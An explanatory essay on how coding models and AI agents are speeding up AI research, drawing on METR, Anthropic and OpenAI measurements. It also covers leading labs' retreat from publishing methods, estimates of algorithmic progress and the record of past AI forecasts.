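Code completion began as a convenience for programmers. In June 2021 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, previewed Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes a version with 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. It solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster, but the finished model was no better at programming than one trained from scratch.

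So general text had helped little with code, at least in that experiment. Code helped general AI more, because developers added it to the training data of general models and AI companies later used coding tools to build their next models.

### Does code in the training data help with other tasks?

Developers often include code in pretraining because they believe it improves reasoning. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different amounts of code and tested them on tasks that involve no programming. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a reasoning score of 50% to about 54%. Reasoning was best when about a quarter of the data was code. A model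 trained only on code did much worse on general knowledge, as expected, since programs contain few facts about the world.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found a more uneven pattern in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* More code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into formal expressions, but it could hurt performance on tests of grammar and real-world knowledge. In the paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek's researchers also tested code as preparation for mathematics. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 21.9% of a set of school-level problems when trained on code first, and 19.1% when trained on general text first.

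Code therefore seems to help most with tasks that resemble it, such as those with explicit steps and exact answers. The gains are modest, and all these models are tiny by current standards. Repeating the comparison on a leading model would require training a second one without code, which no company has an obvious reason to pay for.

### Does practice on code and mathematics carry over?

Code is also useful in post-training because a computer can test programs automatically, just as it can check answers to mathematics problems. Developers have therefore used reinforcement learning heavily in both fields, with methods such as GRPO, and hoped that the resulting skill would carry over to other tasks.

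In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested that hope on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the models trained on problems from another field. Scores in the other three improved meaningfully only with training on the same kind of problem. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data and the other fields are rare, so reinforcement learning may mostly have brought out abilities the models already had. Xu and Wang's experiment with number puzzles suggested the same.

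Whether training on one skill improves others also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open-weight models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other tasks, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

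This kind of partial transfer makes progress look more general than it is, because most benchmarks also consist of problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### How much AI research does AI do?

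Coding tools that once suggested lines meanwhile became agents that write, run and correct whole programs. The Decoder reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production systems, and each engineer was shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This does not show that they did eight times as much research. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa points out that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same job. He adds that researchers may also be producing a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before, which may be worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code.

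In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how people and AI divide the work of building AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Scripps News says that person mainly reviews and approves the result.

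Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, so they depend on its own judgement of who was in charge of each task. They also don't measure how much the work mattered, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research tasks while still making all the decisions that determine whether the next model is good.

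OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but at 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

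METR's own tests show a similar split between checkable work and work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models can complete tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of about two. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,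 2026).

### The feedback loop

A coding tool can speed up work on its successor. Researchers with a better tool run more experiments and find improvements, which go into a new model that is a better tool. Anthropic regularly tests one small part of this loop by asking Claude to speed up the training code for a small AI model. The company's results, as quoted on the link blog skybrian, show an average speed-up of about 3 times from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

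Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose a new AI model takes 12 months to develop, and each model makes research 25% faster. If each set of improvements is 10% harder to find than the last, the next model takes 12 × 1.10 / 1.25, or about 10.6 months, and the one after that takes 9.3. If each set is 25% harder, every model takes 12 months. If each is 40% harder, the next model takes 13.4 months, and development slows down even though the tools are improving. METR describes Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's model of whether such feedback could sustain itself.

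The best evidence so far comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this.

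Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

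### Compute, experiments and judgement

Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project. Here is an invented project before and after a tool makes coding ten times faster.

| Stage | Before (days) | After (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 2 | 2 |
| Writing the code | 10 | 1 |
| Running the experiment | 6 | 6 |
| Checking the results | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

The project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the other stages would still take ten days, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered it when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it.

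Compute is the limit that people discuss most, because an experiment needs chips however quickly someone writes its code. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. A simple formula with the same property is

pace = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. With unchanged compute, the formula turns that into a pace almost four times as fast, about double what METR estimated. The formula is crude, and the staff were answering informal polls about a model that not everyone used, but the mismatch is a good reason to discount what people report about their own productivity.

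METR looked for limits in training compute, compute for experiments, data and the supply of better algorithms. It saw no evidence that any would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR's view of these limits had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis. The agents also need chips. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

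Even with enough chips, an agent that writes the code in an hour must still wait for a long pretraining run to finish. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, as Baidu's power laws suggested in 2017, and Claude's 52-fold result shows how much faster a small experiment can become. A company's largest runs may not speed up as much, because its engineers have already spent years removing waste from them. An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), cautioned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than the volume of code and experiments.

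There is stronger evidence that human judgement is a limit, though the limit may not last. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, which has inherited the name Codex. One said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also reports that post-training researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named, and that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

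### Is the acceleration smaller than it looks?

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents do in real research. He calculates from the companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist on the same job, and because real assignments are messier than test questions.

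Naam's figures usefully correct forecasts that treat a 27-hour benchmark task as 27 hours of research, but they are weaker evidence against the speed-up itself. A researcher who runs four agents at once can gain a lot of time even if two fail, provided the failures are easy to spot. Naam's other objections bear more directly on METR's estimate. Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and agents. The evidence therefore supports the doubling fairly well as a description of Anthropic's benchmark scores, but much less well as a measure of AI's contribution.

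Publication matters less to this loop than to any earlier spillover in speech, translation or routing. Google's translation researchers had to publish the transformer before OpenAI could build GPT on it, whereas Anthropic uses its own coding tools before anyone else does. The recent speed-up came from models that Anthropic has not released. A rule about papers or weights would not affect a company's internal use of its models, so some proposals to slow the loop concern what companies do with their models before release.

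## 2022–2026: leading companies stop publishing their methods

As late as March 2022, Google's DeepMind published a finding that every competitor could use. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. It also disclosed that Chinchilla, the model it built using this finding, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. A year later, OpenAI left out both the model's size and the amount of training data from its report on GPT-4, a much stronger model.

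### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a description that fitted many large models of the time. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". With GPT-2, by contrast, it had described the method and held back the weights.

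OpenAI did explain how it had forecast GPT-4's performance. It trained smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI's graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the forecast had worked without learning how large the model was. The successful forecast was still useful to a competitor, because it made an expensive training run look less risky.

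The report doesn't say which of the two reasons mattered more. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition mattered more for the time being, and that he expected safety to become more important later. A rival could use GPT-4's parameter count to estimate the cost of catching up, but it is hard to see how a criminal would use it. The safety argument makes more sense if the danger is a faster race between developers, but then safety and commercial interest are both reasons to withhold details from rivals, and an outsider can't tell which one motivated OpenAI. OpenAI did plan to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

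### Google DeepMind delays its papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had started to hold back its research. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, the company had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

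DeepMind's motive is clearer than OpenAI's. Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers would do little to speed up an AI race, and they would help outsiders find flaws in systems already in use. A company acting mainly on safety grounds would have been more willing to publish them.

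The evidence comes from interviews with current and former staff rather than a published policy. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

### What companies still disclose

By 2026 the most capable systems were also the least transparent, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies increasingly withheld training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025, according to another chapter, *Responsible AI* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Part of the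 drop in the average may come from changes to the transparency index, which in 2025 added questions and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

An overall score is a poor guide to whether a company publishes its methods, because the index also covers risks, safeguards and rules for users. The next table shows separate scores for some of these areas for six well-known models. All figures except the overall score are percentages of the available points.

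| Model | Overall score | Basic facts about the model | Compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 32 | 75 | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 4, Meta (open weights) | 31 | 75 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen 3, Alibaba (open weights) | 26 | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4, Anthropic | 46 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | 41 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| o3, OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

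OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than the open-weight developers did, but almost nothing about how they built their models. Claude 4's overall transparency score was above average. So the AI Index's finding is right about methods but less accurate about transparency as a whole. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything if it isn't competing to build the strongest model.

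### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not explain the training procedure. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

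DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper. The method is fairly simple. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it questions with checkable answers, and used GRPO to reward correct answers in the right format. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without training on any worked examples of reasoning. R1 itself, which went through several more stages of training, reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed, which would have saved other laboratories some effort. According to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025.

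Four months is shorter than DeepMind's reported embargo, but it is only a rough measure of how long secrecy can delay an idea. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before the release. DeepSeek had already published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also showed every competitor that long reasoning was worth trying when it released o1 with those graphs. A company that kept the method and the model to itself might have stayed ahead for longer.

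Famous cases are also a biased sample. People know about the o1 case because a rival matched the model and explained how, whereas a trick that no other laboratory has found would not appear in any history. The case does show that one rival can end a secret by publishing, since every other developer could then use DeepSeek's recipe, whatever OpenAI preferred.

### Open weights in 2026

Companies can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data or methods. Stanford HAI includes early-2026 results from an openness index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives points for disclosing training data and methods as well as for access to weights. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 from China, Mistral Large 3 from France, and the open-weight gpt-oss from OpenAI, which kept its main models closed, earned no points for disclosing pretraining data. The only models that did were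 Olmo 3 and K2 Think, both from research institutes.

Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Meanwhile, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank, and Lynch puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026.

### Measuring an idea by the compute it saves

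The effect of this secrecy depends on how useful the withheld methods are. Researchers usually measure a method's usefulness by the compute it saves. If training a model to a certain loss takes 1,000 units of compute with the old method and 250 with a new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because it is as useful as having four times as many chips. Algorithmic progress is the growth of these savings over time.

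The standard estimate of the rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which each model's size and data count for more the later it appeared, as if better methods had enlarged them:

L = E + A / (N_eff)^α + B / (D_eff)^β

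L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that can't be removed, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff is the number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date, and D_eff is the amount of data multiplied by a similar factor. The rate of progress is calculated from how fast these factors must grow to fit the results.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year, even if chips got no cheaper. At the ends of the interval, it would cost about $19 million or $55 million. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods had. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later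 gains from methods such as GRPO.

### A few ideas account for most of the saving

A steady rate suggests a steady supply of ideas, each slightly reducing the compute needed for training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those ideas and could not find enough to account for Ho's estimate, which implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the savings from some improvements evidently overlap.

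Gundlach and colleagues found the missing efficiency when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases. Chinchilla's rule also becomes more valuable with scale, because the balance of model size and training data that Kaplan recommended gets further from the best one as models get larger. The researchers extended these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

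| Change | Factor saved at 2023 scale | Equivalent doublings of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Each share is a fraction of the total doublings, because the factors multiply. Almost three quarters of the measured progress therefore came from a design that Google researchers published to improve translation. Google and DeepMind published the two largest items before DeepMind began delaying its papers.

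These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, and nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Better data, which they did not test, might explain some of that gap, and they cite a September 2026 interview by Patel and Han titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". Ho's figure may also be too high, because later models tended to be larger and the statistical analysis may have attributed some of the effect of size to better methods.

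If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, progress looks very different depending on a developer's budget. At a very small scale, better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade. For a company training the largest models, the gain was in the thousands. Part of the measured progress also requires no new ideas. If a company trains a larger transformer each year without changing its method, its models will still look steadily more efficient compared with an LSTM.

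### How much is a company's private technique worth?

The studies by Ho and Gundlach mostly concern widely known methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what individual companies add. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression divides each score into the effects of training compute, release period (which captures progress shared by all developers), company, and factors specific to the model.

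The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues express scores as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so that they can add up the contributions.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute (about 5,000 times as much) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
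| Company technique | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

The extra compute alone would have been more than enough. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and they think any company or country would be unlikely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

Private technique matters much more for smaller models. A small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. The compute needed by the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period, and company technique and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop.

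"Secret sauce" is a slightly misleading name for a company's factor, which includes its data, its engineering and any stronger model it used as a teacher. Some of that isn't secret. Microsoft, for instance, had published papers on training small models with textbook-like data. The factor is also hardest to measure for the companies whose secrets people care about most. The study's formula gives about 10 for OpenAI and about 9 for Anthropic, but the uncertainty is so wide that neither differs clearly from having no advantage. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of compute for closed models because the companies don't publish the figures. They also left out reasoning models, where a new training method could matter more.

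One study finds that a single design brought a gain of a factor of hundreds, and the other that compute explains nearly everything. Both can be true because Mertens and colleagues start in late 2022, when practically every language model was already a transformer, and a method that all the models share can't explain the differences between them. Compute dominated in those years partly because the transformer had made it so useful, and partly because no comparable idea arrived.

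### What withholding an idea would achieve

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how long a secret method keeps a company ahead. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. A rival without the method can make up for it with more compute. If the rival's compute grows at that rate, it needs log f / log 4.1 years to match a method that cuts the compute required by a factor of f.

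| Withheld | Factor | Time for a rival's compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good improvement | 2 | 6 months |
| All shared progress from early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 | 17 months |
| The largest company advantage (small models) | 61 | 2.9 years |
| The transformer, at 2023 scale | 352 | 4.2 years |

These times are best read as upper limits for a rival with enough money. It might find the method on its own, as DeepSeek did with reasoning, or use a substitute, such as a convolutional network in place of the transformer. A rival that can't afford the extra compute could stay behind for much longer.

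Going by the table, people who want to slow general AI by publishing less could achieve more by withholding one idea in a generation than by withholding a thousand ordinary papers. But someone would have to recognise that idea, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such improvements can look modest in small experiments. A new method might even do worse than the old one at first. In 2017, a reviewer who had only small translation models to judge from would have seen a useful saving but no sign of a factor of 352. The company would therefore have to withhold every plausible candidate, which was roughly MIRI's policy, or reassess each method as it was scaled up, by which time the paper would usually be out.

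If the scale of compute accounts for most of the lead at the frontier, sharing a method helps rivals less than a company may fear, which somewhat strengthens the case for publishing. The benefits would go mainly to developers of smaller models, who need efficient methods most. Mertens and colleagues note that such methods also make AI cheaper for malicious users, though not necessarily the most advanced AI. But the largest companies gain the most from an idea whose value grows with scale, even when it is free to everyone.

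If all the leading companies stopped publishing, it would probably hurt the smaller ones first. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute might catch up, assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. It acknowledges that private innovations could slow catch-up considerably, but argues that small developers would still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. DeepSeek's papers are a good reason to expect that companies will continue to share some of their progress.

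### The case for openness

Only some of the arguments for openness require companies to publish their methods. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, had scientific benefits in mind when she criticised DeepMind's new rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes her calling them "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein system, and said, "It's hard to imagine projects of this importance being released so readily". More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News. AlphaFold is a strong example of the benefits of openness, but the reported restrictions were about protecting Google's position in AI, and a company could keep publishing its biology research while holding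 back work on Gemini.

Others want outsiders to check what companies are doing. *We need to know what's happening with AI* (Transformer, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying "we need more transparency in managing AI risks." Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who both work on AI policy, argued that careful regulation "is simply impossible" if the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built". Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework".

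According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring weeks before it published the model's safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes such tests. The proposed remedies are prompt disclosure of dangerous capabilities, fuller risk forecasts, and either whistleblower protection or outside audits, none of which would require a company to explain how it trained the model.

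Safety research is harder to separate from methods. Outsiders can test a closed model by asking it questions, but they need its weights to study what happens inside it, and explaining its behavior may require knowing how its developer trained it. DeepSeek-R1 gave researchers a strong reasoning model to examine and a description of its training, which every other developer could also use. A rule that kept such a paper from developers but not from safety researchers would be hard to enforce unless companies gave access only to chosen researchers, much as OpenAI suggested in 2023.

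Forecasters also need information. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether the feedback loop between AI tools and AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people. In the model, this depends on the range of research tasks AI can do and on efficiency, which is how much research each unit of compute yields on the tasks AI already does. Each needs a return above 1, meaning that it must more than double when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

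Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% deserves little weight on its own. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, and Tadepalli wants better data from frontier models. The companies could supply much of this data by reporting how much less compute they need each year to reach a fixed score, without describing the methods behind the savings.

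## 2016–2026: what forecasters expected and what happened

Withholding an idea as important as the transformer could delay competitors for years, but only if somebody recognised its importance before publication. The performance of AI as a whole in one year or in ten is easier to forecast, and researchers and professional forecasters have recorded many such predictions. They mostly underestimated progress, although they expected a few things too soon.

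### The right destination by the wrong route

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, three Facebook researchers (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) described an assistant they hoped to build, which would take instructions in ordinary language, look things up on the internet and perhaps write programs. This describes the AI agents of 2026 quite well. But the researchers thought that decades of work on narrow problems had not addressed that goal, and they expected narrow systems to stay narrow. They wrote that a speech recogniser would never translate speech "by simply being instructed to do so", because a programmer would have to add the extra modules by hand.

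That was true of the speech recognisers of 2015. Seven years later, OpenAI's Whisper could transcribe speech or translate it into English, depending on a marker in its input, though OpenAI had trained it on examples of both tasks. General models that accept sound now translate it on request. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had planned a different route, a simulated kindergarten where a scripted teacher would reward the machine for errands such as fetching an apple. They thought existing methods could not store skills and combine them. Mikolov was unusually well placed to see the other route because he had earlier built neural language models for speech recognisers.

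In July 2017, less than a month after Google posted the transformer paper, Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, wrote in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios". He argued that neural networks were succeeding partly because standards had dropped. Early translation researchers wanted output that intelligence agencies could rely on, whereas somebody reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist. He asked whether such systems could answer science questions as well as a competent middle-school pupil. Two years later Aristo, which the Allen Institute for AI had built on transformer language models, correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam. Darwiche had also asked how far one could get by fitting functions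 to data. That was the right question, but nobody in 2017 knew enough to answer it.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace's team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2138. The two questions ought to have nearly the same answer, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

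In the 2022 survey, researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task had moved only to 2060, although the transformer, GPT-3 and Codex had all appeared since the previous survey. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the forecast was 2047. Different people answered each time, but ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' minds far more than the papers behind it had.

The 2016 respondents also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and it did so about three years early. They thought research-level mathematics, including choosing which theorems to prove, was 50 years away. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several people told its author, Ajeya Cotra, that agents still could not explain such results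 well enough to write a paper about them, so the mathematics forecast has not failed completely.

Forecasters were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but that year researchers presented a robot as unusually fast because it could fold a garment in about two minutes.

### Forecasts of test scores

Surveys ask about distant dates, and respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt instead offered professional forecasters prize money for predicting AI's best scores on four tests, including MATH, a test of competition mathematics that his group had created. The best system then scored 6.9% on MATH, and one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far out of reach. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt,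 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%.

Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with further training on mathematical text. Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been around 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a good track record to forecast the score for 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of even those predictions.

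Forecasting went better the next year. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of the range that Steinhardt himself had predicted. He had also listed where improvements might come from. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he gave himself credit for most of that list but noted that he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He suspected that some of the gain came from a training step OpenAI had added only to make solutions easier to split into lines. A similar step had raised another model's score on school mathematics from 74% to 82%.

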